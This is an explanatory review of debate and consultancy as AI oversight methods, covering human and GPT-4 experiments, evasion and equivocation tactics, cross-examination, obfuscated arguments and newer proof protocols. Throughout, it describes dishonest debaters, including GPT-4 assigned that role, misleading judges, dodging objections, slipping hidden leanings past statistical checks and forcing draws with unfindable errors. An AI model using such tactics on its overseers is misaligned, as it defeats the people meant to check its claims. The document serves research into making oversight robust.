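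When the judge asked about radiation, the consultant quoted a passage saying that almost the whole world was dangerously radioactive after the war. It then answered that radiation was not the immediate reason the man could not leave "on the particular day in question", although the question was why he never leaves. The judge missed the switch and gave 80% to the wrong answer. An opponent could have pointed out the switch in one sentence, without new evidence.

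When one debater misinterprets a quote, the other can offer a competing interpretation, but verifying the quote doesn't show the judge which one is right. When GPT-4 argued both sides of the Pashkov question, both debaters quoted his remark about favoring disturbances close to the United States. One said it revealed his motive, and the other said it was a cover for his real plan. They also drew opposite conclusions from the line about the invoice in the stolen car. After seven rounds, the judge called the debate "circular" and ended it with 65% confidence in the correct answer.

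### How much do debaters and consultants quote?

Michael and colleagues measured how much of the story the speakers revealed for the first time in each round. The debate figures combine both debaters. The share of new quotes is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Format | New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | All characters per round (limit 1,500) | New quotes as share of text | Quoted material that was repeated |
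|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 1,319 | 27% | 3% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 1,004 | 40% | 2% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 1,188 | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 926 | 18% | 26% |

Human consultants quoted more per round than two debaters combined, and their sessions lasted longer. Debate judges were right more often than consultancy judges, even though they saw fewer than 1,000 characters of the story over a whole session, while consultancy judges saw about 1,600.

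Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to rely on quotes because the judge has no other reason to believe the consultant's claims. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters don't need to quote as much.

This explanation fits the fact that quotes can't show that something is missing from a story. In a consultancy on "The Desert and the Stars", the honest consultant argued that the story never mentions a woman farmer. Only the whole text could have fully proved this, and the consultant offered to paste it in before realizing how long it was. The judge ended up giving the right answer a 98% probability, but remarked that key evidence might have been left out. In a debate, an opponent defending the other answer would have looked for a woman farmer, and failing to produce one would have been evidence that the story has none.

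The researchers did not test their explanation, and a simpler one is that some of the extra quotation in consultancies may come from judges requesting text without knowing where the relevant passages are. That would also explain why the extra quotation helped judges so little. In feedback sessions, the researchers encouraged judges to press consultants for quotes, including full-length blocks from the beginning and end of the story. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy did so, and two of the consultant's eleven speeches were taken up by passages that don't mention the Cubans.

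### Accurate statements that steer the judge

A judge can also reach the right verdict and still come away with beliefs that the winner wanted to plant. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that existing guarantees for debate do not prevent this. Usually many sets of true statements would win the same debate, and the debater chooses among them. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, a question the judge was never asked to consider.

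One proof concerns a mathematical form of debate that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024. The debate is about a long computation with random steps, which produces a string of T zeros and ones. The last digit is the computation's answer. At each step, debater A states the probability that the next digit is a 1, and the two debaters use that probability to draw the digit at random. Debater B can stop the debate and challenge the probability. The judge then samples that step many times and rules on whether A's probability was close enough. If B never objects, the last digit decides the debate.

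Suppose A also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact. A adds a small amount, Δ, to every probability if the answer is yes and subtracts it if the answer is no. Holland and colleagues show that if Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest B will almost never object. Here d is at least 150 and grows with how sensitive the computation's answer is to small errors. A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1.

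Meanwhile, the transcript reveals the hidden fact. The information it carries, measured in bits, grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a fixed share of all the information there is about the fact. (The paper's discussion gives the growth as ΔT, but the theorem gives Δ²T.) Similarly, one toss of a slightly bent coin reveals almost nothing about which way it is bent, but a long enough series of tosses reveals the direction.

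Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy that lets B object to a persistent lean over a window of W steps, even if no single number is far enough off to object to. With this rule, an A that has no lean still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true. An A whose lean is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 time in 150. The judge must check more as the window grows, and the guarantee covers only this way of leaking information.

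The theorem's assumptions fit debates about stories poorly. The largest lean it guarantees to be safe is 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. Michael's human debates averaged 2.7 rounds. The leak could therefore matter in a long automated computation but not in a conversation.

The theorem also assumes that every step has a true probability that the judge can check by sampling, but nobody can sample the probability that Pashkov meant to frame the Cubans. In an ordinary debate, a debater can slant a case in a single turn much more than the theorem suggests by choosing a few sentences out of thousands, and no statistical test will detect it.

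The paper also measures the information available to the judge, which is different from whether the judge is deceived. A debater who hinted at neglected maintenance only when it had occurred would score highly, although the hint was true, while one who always hinted at it would score zero. Holland and colleagues mention an alternative measure of how close the judge's beliefs come to a target the debater has chosen, but their theorems use the first measure. They report no debates between people or models, and in their setting the slant barely affects the verdict, so the result is not evidence about how the wrong side wins.

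Their more general point, that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct understanding, does apply to the QuALITY experiments. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant on "The Cool War" and defended the correct answer, it told the judge that Pashkov, disguised as Colonel James, had escaped in a flier with a novelist. In the quoted passage, Colonel James pulls the novelist aboard, but the surrounding text shows that Pashkov stayed on the ground. Unlike the statements in the theorem, GPT-4's claim was false. The judge then assigned 99% probability to the correct answer, which counted as a success in the experiment.

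## How do debaters dodge questions, and what stops them?

A debater who has no good answer to an objection can dodge it. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how evasion spoiled the debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, and the rules they wrote in response.

The debaters were people, and most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). At first, debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, and online workers judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The team then switched to capable, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but even they did not reliably find the right answer.

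### Evasion in free-text debates

In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant, suggesting one possible meaning, and adding a question of its own about a different part of the argument. The honest debater then had two questions to deal with and no answer to the original one.

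Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters ignore questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or complain that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections had received a reply. In many debates, both debaters kept restating the best part of their case in slightly different words, although debate is meant to narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it.

Debaters also dodge by answering a different question, as the GPT-4 consultant did in "The Spy in the Elevator" when it switched from "never" to one particular day. A debater can also change position by using a word in one sense to defend a claim and in another to draw a conclusion from it. In the iceberg debates, "the iceberg" included or excluded the trapped air depending on which step was under attack.

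Honest debaters also fail to engage with their opponents. Michael and colleagues asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, how well debaters responded to each other's arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 debaters 1.6. A judge who treats every unanswered point as a sign of dishonesty will often be wrong.

Stalling works because the judge's time is limited. Michael's rules deducted 0.05 points from the judge for each extra round but nothing from the debaters, because the team did not want to reward a losing debater for losing quickly. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, so a judge who said 50–50 scored −1. For a well-calibrated judge, going from 90% to 92% confidence raised the expected score by slightly more than the deduction for one round. A judge who expects another dodge has no reason to ask for another round.

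The debaters' scores used the same logarithm, without the length penalty. A dishonest debater who leaves the judge at 50–50 scores −1, while one who leaves the judge 90% sure of the right answer scores −3.3, so confusing the judge is much better than losing clearly. In human consultancies, judges averaged −1.24, so they would have done better to answer 50–50 at the start. The length penalty explains at most about 0.2 of that. The scores don't show how much of the rest came from stalling and how much from ordinary deception.

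### Stating exactly what is in dispute

Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with a fixed sequence of moves. In their small example, the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The right answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine.

1. Both debaters support their position at the same time with two to four short claims. The dishonest debater might say that there are five primes up to 10 and four more up to 20.
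2. Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument. The honest debater accepts the count of four but objects that there are only four primes up to 10.
3. The dishonest debater must concede the objection or challenge it. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument, and four plus four does not make nine. The dishonest debater therefore challenges it.
4. A new round begins, and its only subject is whether there are four or five primes up to 10. The dishonest debater has to split this claim too, for example into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.
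5. The rounds continue until they reach a set limit or nobody is challenging an objection. The judge rules on the last claim in dispute, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

Limiting the next round to a weak point stops a debater from steering away from it. Both debaters must also make a positive case at the same time, because the team had noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a case the other side had framed. Dishonest framings often used individually true claims to break the problem down in a misleading way, so the rules let debaters object to an argument's structure as well as its separate claims.

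The drawback is that one exchange decides the whole debate. Each argument, including the claim it supports, had to fit in 250 characters, and so did each debater's objections. When several objections were open, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one to pursue, to test the rules as hard as possible. An honest debater who contested a minor point and explained it badly could then lose a debate in which every other argument was sound. The judge also sees a small claim without most of its context, which leaves more room to argue about what the words mean.

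### Cross-examining a copy

The dishonest debater can dodge questions because the phrase "between 5 and 10" is ambiguous. Five is prime, so the count depends on whether the range includes it. If it does, the range contains two primes, as the dishonest debater said, but the total counts 5 twice because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If the range leaves out 5, no prime is counted twice, but the range contains only one prime, 7. In free text, the dishonest debater could include 5 when defending the count and leave it out when defending the sum.

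Cross-examination makes this harder. The system can copy a debater as it was when it wrote a given statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which has seen nothing that happened since. In the primes example, the honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means in symbols before deciding what to attack. The copy answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater objects to the count of two. If the dishonest debater later claims to have included 5, the honest debater shows the judge the earlier answer.

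Questioning a copy of the dishonest debater makes dodging harder because the best answer depends on which step the honest debater will attack, and the copy doesn't know which one that is. It must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting other copies. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each. The judge sees only the exchange a debater chooses to present, and presenting it takes up space that debater would otherwise have used for an argument. Debaters can also number an earlier passage and refer back to its exact words, which makes it harder for the opponent to misquote.

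In theory, cross-examination extends the 2018 result from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long. Suppose the dispute is about a long computation whose memory is too big to write out. Without cross-examination, the dishonest debater can give only a rough description of the memory at the halfway point, and can adjust it to suit whichever half the honest debater attacks. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for any single digit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form one complete record, which the honest debater can search for the mistake. By repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake, the honest debater narrows the dispute to one step that the judge can check. If the dishonest debater then changes a digit, the honest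 debater asks the copies for that digit until one contradicts the new value.

This assumes that the honest debater can find a mistake in an enormous record. Real debaters often can't, which makes obfuscated arguments possible.

There are practical weaknesses too. A debater may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge only the most useful answer. If a dishonest debater's copies choose between two answers by tossing a coin, asking ten times will almost certainly produce both. But if an honest debater's copies independently make a mistake 5% of the time, asking ten times will produce at least one mistake about 40% of the time, which the dishonest debater can present as a contradiction.

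Barnes and colleagues also worried that training under this rule could swing back and forth without settling, because they suspected that the game has no stable solution. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, but its answers must match those of its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot talk in secret and lose if they choose different moves. Any method that lets a player predict a teammate also lets the other team predict them both.

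### Holding people to their answers

Nobody can copy a person, so the team designed two substitutes. In one, when an answer surprises the debater who asked the question, both debaters return to the round in which the disputed words appeared. The opponent confirms the answer, and the questioner can then choose different moves. If a debate ends without going back, each side could predict the other's answers. This method depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep going back forever.

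The other substitute uses teams of two, with one partner from each team out of the room. The two debaters in the room write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If a debater suspects an opponent of tailoring an answer to the situation, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate, sees both answers, and guesses which one came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is correct, the challenger's team wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

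A commenter on the account by Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge, even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. The commenter suggested asking only yes-or-no questions, with the challenger winning if the two partners disagree. But challengers could then ask questions so obscure that honest partners would disagree, and another commenter noted that dishonest partners could agree to always say yes.

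Carro and colleagues used a simpler commitment in their debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, requiring each debater to keep to one general position throughout. For example, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue consistently with the false belief that such aircraft had never existed. Without this rule, the researchers expected models trained to be truthful to drift towards arguing the same position in different words. They applied the rule to both debates and consultancies, so comparing the two formats does not show the rule's effect.

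In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic also has to agree or disagree with the proposed answer before any speeches begin, and neither side can switch during the debate. This stops the critic from waiting to see which side is winning before choosing one, but it doesn't make either side answer a particular objection.

None of these experiments shows how much holding debaters to their words improves verdicts. Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but that was an impression from their own debates, and they did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it. Their written target was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading, and they do not claim to have reached it.

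### When a debater says "I don't know"

A debater facing cross-examination can refuse to answer, say the question makes no sense, or claim not to know the answer. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the questioner could rephrase the question and, if the refusals continued, show the judge one of them as evidence of evasion. A debater who won't commit to a statement should also lose the right to rely on it. In the primes example, a debater who won't say whether 5 is in the range can't use the number of primes in that range to reach a total of nine.

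This works best when the debater could obviously answer the question. On harder questions, an honest debater may not know the answer. Barnes once played both sides of a physics debate and was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, but could not say where. Judges who punish every "I don't know" will therefore punish some honest debaters, but if they accept every one, dishonest debaters can use it to dodge any question. The team expected that any dishonest strategy that did defeat cross-examination would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

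Another response is to set rules under which a model defending a false claim gains nothing by stalling. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a person questioning a single model, for a limited number of rounds, about a claim whose wording stays fixed. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have succeeded, and rejects it at the first failed check or if the rounds run out. Replies that only clarify something do not count as evidence.

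The checks need a known chance of catching a false claim. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has ten requirements and one conflict, it fails this check at least 10% of the time, whatever the model says. If the organizer makes no mistakes, 29 such checks bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%.

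Every check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may give a poor answer or the person may make a mistake. If both get each check right 95% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to about 77% after five checks and 60% after ten. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with one language model questioning another, with no human participants. Accepting only the answers that the model had not revised selected the more accurate ones for some pairs of models but not others. In two further tests, the questioning model rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend.

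The default is also harder to apply to a debate than to a single claim. When two debaters defend opposing answers, rejecting one means accepting the other, so someone has to decide which side must prove its case.

### What a concession or a silence tells the judge

When the dishonest debater concedes that there are four primes up to 10, the judge learns a lot, because the concession ruins the debater's own total. Barnes and colleagues tried to turn this into a general rule. When a debate ended early because no objection was still in dispute, they told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded, and that there were no other obvious objections.

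They were "pretty sure" that this rule was wrong, because an honest debater may have good reason to concede a bad objection. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and the dishonest debater raises an objection that would succeed 20% of the time if they argued about it. Challenging the objection would make the whole debate depend on it, so the honest debater's chance would drop to 80%. If conceding would leave that chance at 85%, the honest debater does better to concede. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, although it would have failed four times out of five. Changing the rule does not fully solve this, because what the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which in turn depends on what the judge will infer.

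The judges also had to assume that at least one debater never lied, so that anything both sides accepted had to be true. A judge can then decide the debate by catching one debater in a lie. But an honest debater can share a mistake with the opponent, and then both sides accept something false. The team argued that the assumption need not always hold, because honesty is still the best way to play if it beats every dishonest strategy. But they worried about training, where both debaters may start out dishonest and the rules may not reward the one who lies less. One commenter expected the more blatant liar to get caught sooner, which would push training toward honesty. That depends on judges punishing lies about side issues, and a debater caught in a lie will probably say that it was irrelevant.

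Michael and colleagues had no formal concession rule, but their judges could still draw conclusions from what a debater left unanswered. This helped the honest debater in the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, where the dishonest debater never contested the evidence about the invoice. But in the five lost debates tagged "lack of clash", the honest debater failed to respond, and a judge who took silence as agreement would have moved towards the wrong answer. Nobody counted such silences in the debates that honest debaters won, so the risk of relying on silence is hard to measure.

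A debater's silence sometimes means nothing, because the debater had no chance to reply. In Michael's debates, after the opening statements, debater A spoke and then debater B, and the judge could stop once both had finished, so A never got to answer B's last speech. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the two sides wrote simultaneously, so neither could answer the other's last argument. A debater can also run out of space, since an opponent can make several false claims in 750 characters and refuting one of them may take most of the next turn. Silence is good evidence only when the debater had a turn and enough room to reply, and had something to lose by staying quiet.

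Michael and colleagues describe two ways to deal with dodging. A cautious judge can rule for a side only when that side has positively proved its case, though this gives up some of the power of the 2018 proposal. As debaters and judges improve, judges could rely more on claims that the other side fails to refute. The team also suggested letting judges require a reply to every claim, but only as an idea for future experiments.

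### Letting judges ask questions

Letting the judge ask questions is the only defense against evasion discussed here that researchers have tested by comparing accuracy with and without it.

In the early trials run by Michael and colleagues, debaters decided when to stop. They could not tell whether they had satisfied the judge, and an opponent could draw them into arguing the same point repeatedly. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. So in the final format, the judge could question the debaters and tell one side what it still had to show. Letting both debaters see the judge's credences helps the honest debater correct a misunderstanding, but it also shows the dishonest debater what is working.

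The participants learned which questions were hard to dodge. A dishonest consultant can deny that the other side has any evidence, so the participants recommended asking for evidence against the other answer. A consultant who offers none has visibly failed to support their own side. The participants also advised judges to describe their own version of the opposing story and challenge the consultant to disprove it. A helpful manner was no sign of honesty, because the team told all debaters and consultants to be cooperative and answer even unimportant questions.

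The questions in the "Muck Man" consultancy succeeded because the judge could use the position numbers to check whether the consultant had answered them. The judge has nothing to check after a question such as "Is there any evidence for the other answer?", because honest and dishonest consultants can both say there is none. This may partly explain why judges questioning GPT-4 consultants were right 87% of the time when the consultant was dishonest but only 74% when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies exposed the dishonest consultants, while judges never stopped doubting the honest ones.

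Adding questions to debates did not clearly improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no significant effect from letting the judge ask questions between rounds in preliminary trials with the model Qwen3.5-122B. Elasky and Nakasako's team dropped the feature and described the result as consistent with that of Khan and colleagues, whose interactive debates let the judge comment or question either side after each round. The paper mentions its trials in one sentence, without sample sizes or accuracy figures, so the trials may have missed a modest benefit. The judge could also see the whole problem and the proposed answer, which left less for questions to uncover than in a debate about a story the judge cannot read.

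Judges' questions may add little when an opponent can point out what the other side has left out, even if the judge can't see the source. Michael and colleagues list questions as one possible reason why their debates helped judges when earlier one- and two-turn debates on QuALITY had not. But their debates were also open-ended, and their judges could not read any of the story, whereas the earlier judges could read it for 90 seconds, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of questions. At OpenAI, judges could talk to the debaters for as long as an hour, and the dishonest side still often avoided answering.

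## How do ambiguous questions and over-complicated arguments help the wrong side?

If a question or its answer options can be read two ways, each debater can argue for the reading that suits its side, and the judge has to choose between readings as well as answers. Cross-examination can hold a debater to one meaning of its own words, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity in the question or options, which someone else wrote before the debate began.

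### Faulty questions

Michael and colleagues published one debate in which both options were wrong. The judge had to name the specialties of the Red Doctor and the Green Doctor in "Rx", a story about two doctors on an alien planet. The options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". QuALITY gives "Unknown" as correct, but in the story the doctors practice medicine and surgery.

The debater defending "Blood, Brain" admitted at the start that neither option was right and quoted the passage about medicine and surgery. The debater then asked, "what did the question writer think?" Only that reading gave "Blood, Brain" a chance. The Red Doctor runs blood tests and sets up a drip, so a careless writer might have taken him for a blood specialist and added the brain as a contrast. The opponent, defending "Unknown", claimed that the doctors had no specialties and split the work equally, which the story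 contradicts. The judge was "deeply confused", reasoned that "Unknown" won by default if "Blood, Brain" was wrong, and stopped at 60%, which counted in the experiment as a correct verdict.

The debater who told the truth about the story was the dishonest one by the usual convention. The judge took this debater's admission as a reason to reject "Blood, Brain" but did not hold "Unknown" to the same standard. The appeal to the question writer's thinking failed because the debater could find almost nothing about brains. It might have worked with a more plausible option, since an opponent cannot refute a guess about what the question writer had in mind by quoting the story.

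A single ambiguous word can help a debater in the same way. In the "Muck Man" consultancy, the judge had to name the "primary benefit" of becoming a changeling. The dishonest consultant conceded that convicts got shorter sentences but called this a secondary benefit, arguing that a convict gains the powers first and then uses them to work off the sentence. It was unclear from the question whether "primary" meant first in time or most important, and whether the benefit was to the convict or to the company that employs him.

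Answer options can also overlap, so that the same quote fits both. "The Avenger" opens with Robert, an artificially created superhuman, killing Peter, the scientist who helped create him. The judge had to say what the reader can conclude about that scene by the end of the story. The correct answer was that Robert is logical but feels emotional about the killing, and the wrong one was that cold logic has won him over completely. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic, which fits both answers. The honest debater had already pointed out the overlap and quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek in the opening scene. The judge complained that the honest debater was "reliant on early information", although the question was about the opening, and gave 70% to the wrong answer after one round. Michael and colleagues published the debate as an example of a judge stopping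 too soon, but the judge also seems to have misread the question.

Of the 24 lost human debates, three were tagged as having a bad question, four as having a question the judge misread, and two as depending on semantics. Wording therefore played a part in four to nine of the losses, depending on how many debates carried more than one of these tags. The same tags appear only twice among the 25 wrong consultancies, but the counts are too small to show that having an opponent makes disputes over wording more common.

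### What "correct" means

Michael and colleagues told all debaters and judges, including GPT-4 in its prompt, that the debate was over which answer the question writer had marked as correct. This made the argument about the writer's thinking in "Rx" legitimate and let judges use what they knew about how people write test questions. Before hearing any argument, the "Muck Man" judge leaned slightly towards the right answer, partly because it seemed too clever for someone to have made up as a wrong option.

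When a user asks a deployed debate system an ambiguous question, the right reading depends on why the user is asking and what they care about, rather than on what a question writer meant. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters gather this information from the judge before committing to an answer. They warn that a debater could use this step to talk the judge into a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. The judge would then have agreed to the framing before the opponent began to argue about the answer.

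Barnes and colleagues found that some questions in their physics debates were ambiguous, and proposed asking judges which of two answers is better instead of whether a claim is true. For example, "The King of France is bald" is hard to call true or false because France has no king. When judges compare answers, a debater can answer "France has no king", and the judge can prefer that to both "yes" and "no". For problems with unclear wording, the team added a person who explained what the question meant without seeing the debate or the official answer.

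Comparing answers helps only if debaters may propose a better one. In "Rx", the experiment fixed both options, so nobody could defend "medicine and surgery". The judge still needs a standard for "better", and debaters can dispute that standard as easily as the meaning of a word.

The comparative rule can also reward exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge later learns whether the claim was true and picks whichever estimate came closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Some scoring rules, such as the logarithmic one that Michael's team used, fix this because the dishonest debater loses more in the 2% of cases where the claim is false than it gains in the other 98%.

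Researchers know less about how debate training handles ambiguous questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested models on problems with checkable answers and warned that a model judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when the correct answer is ambiguous.

### Errors that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with an error that neither debater can locate for the judge. Every step can be clear and precise, so rules against vagueness don't help.

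Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. This is false for whichever range contains the smaller prime, but the honest debater can't tell which range that is without finding the prime.

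The honest debater therefore has to guess. The dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two, and the honest debater guesses again. Reaching a single number that the judge can test takes about 1,000 rounds, and one wrong guess along the way leads to a number that isn't a factor. In the prime-counting game from the 2018 proposal, Bob could always point to the false half because the theorem assumed he had unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random.

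The trick also works without large numbers. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim, S. The debater picks some other claim, B, that both sides think is about 50% likely, and argues in two steps:

1. If B is true, then S is true.
2. If step 1 holds, then S is true.

Together, the steps prove S, so at least one of them must be wrong. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Step 1 is therefore wrong if B is true, and otherwise only step 2 is wrong. The honest debater knows that one step fails but not which, because nobody knows whether B is true. The dishonest debater can defend each step in the same way with a new uncertain claim. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false.

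A judge would probably be suspicious of such a mechanical argument. In the prime example, the honest debater also has a good reply: factors are hard to find, so failing to name one proves nothing. But in its physics debates, the OpenAI team found versions without these weaknesses, using subclaims that were relevant to the problem and sounded reasonable. An expert might distrust such an argument because similar approaches had gone wrong on other problems, but that feeling comes from practice and is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the problem more than theoretical because these arguments arose naturally in debates between people.

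### Why "some step is wrong" does not persuade

The honest debater can tell the judge that the dishonest debater's argument must contain a mistake. But the dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, and the judge has no easy way to tell which complaint is justified.

Suppose that both sides present arguments with 1,000 steps. The honest argument has no mistakes, and the dishonest one has a mistake in one step. If the judge checks 100 steps of each at random, the honest argument passes, but so does the dishonest one 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge would have to check 950 steps, which is the kind of work the debate was meant to avoid. The judge also can't dismiss a complaint that an argument contains a mistake somewhere, because honest arguments often do. If each step of an honestly written argument has a 0.1% chance of containing a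 mistake, the whole argument is free of mistakes only about 37% of the time.

The honest side may need a long argument. An expert may reach a conclusion quickly, using concepts the judge doesn't have, and need hundreds of steps to justify those concepts from the beginning. Long answers can also impress judges for other reasons, but an obfuscated argument can succeed against a judge who ignores length.

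An obfuscated argument can help a dishonest debater without convincing the judge, because a draw is better than a loss. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that a debater in a classic debate loses by failing to identify a flaw in the opponent's argument, so the dishonest side can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

The QuALITY debates show little sign of this problem. Only one of the 24 lost human debates had the tag "debate is confusing". However, these debates were far too short for an argument with a thousand steps. Michael and colleagues expect that on some questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge. They hope a well-calibrated judge would then report uncertainty instead of giving a confident wrong answer.

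Short speeches limit obfuscation but also make subtle errors harder to explain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* limited speeches to 150 words or fewer, which stopped models from exploiting the judge but left the critic less room to explain what was wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a format in which one debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. This means the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake in a flawed argument.

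1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims. An agreed rule determines how the subclaims settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The system draws a set of answers at random from those probabilities and applies the rule.
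4. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities. The stakes rise every round, so this comparison counts most.

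Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and one of them is false but neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, because exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. These probabilities are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero. Saying 90% is too high does no better.

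The estimator can make the same estimates when the prover is honest and knows that all ten subclaims are true. The prover then gains 0.1 points every time, but this is a small reward for exposing an estimator who was completely wrong about the main claim. If the prover splits later subclaims in the same way, the reward shrinks tenfold at each level unless the stakes rise to match. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

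The number ρ measures how much doubts about subclaims can add up in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. For ten subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 10, so a 10% doubt about each one can overturn the conclusion. In another example, a drug is judged effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong to reverse that majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies exist.

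The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. It also guarantees that a dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average against a suitable estimator, even if its argument is unstable. This protects against endorsing false claims, but the protocol also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability differently.

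The other assumptions are hard to meet. The computation the estimator needs grows so fast with the number of subclaims per step that ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular one. Training must also reach a point where the estimator responds well to whatever strategy the prover adopts, and the reward must reflect the rules accurately. The paper reports no experiments. In 2026, researchers trained language models under the protocol with reinforcement learning and found that the assumptions about good responses and accurate rewards systematically failed. That is evidence about whether models can be trained with this method, but it doesn't show how often obfuscation would fool a judge.

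### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that drops the probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and if a calculation confirms this, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until the judge can rule on one directly.

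Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says that 50 do, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, so Bob objects and wins. If she says that 66 do and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be misreported, so Bob can pick one at random and catch a false one about a quarter of the time, without knowing which papers are misreported. With three such levels, there are nearly a million claims at the bottom, but Bob still catches a lie in about one debate in 64, and over 200 debates he has about a 95% chance of catching one.

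This guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Brown-Cohen's format has weaker guarantees on both points. But the theorem assumes the judge always rules correctly on the last subclaim. If the judge got 1% of those rulings wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 200 debates about 87% of the time, so a single loss would no longer prove that she was lying.

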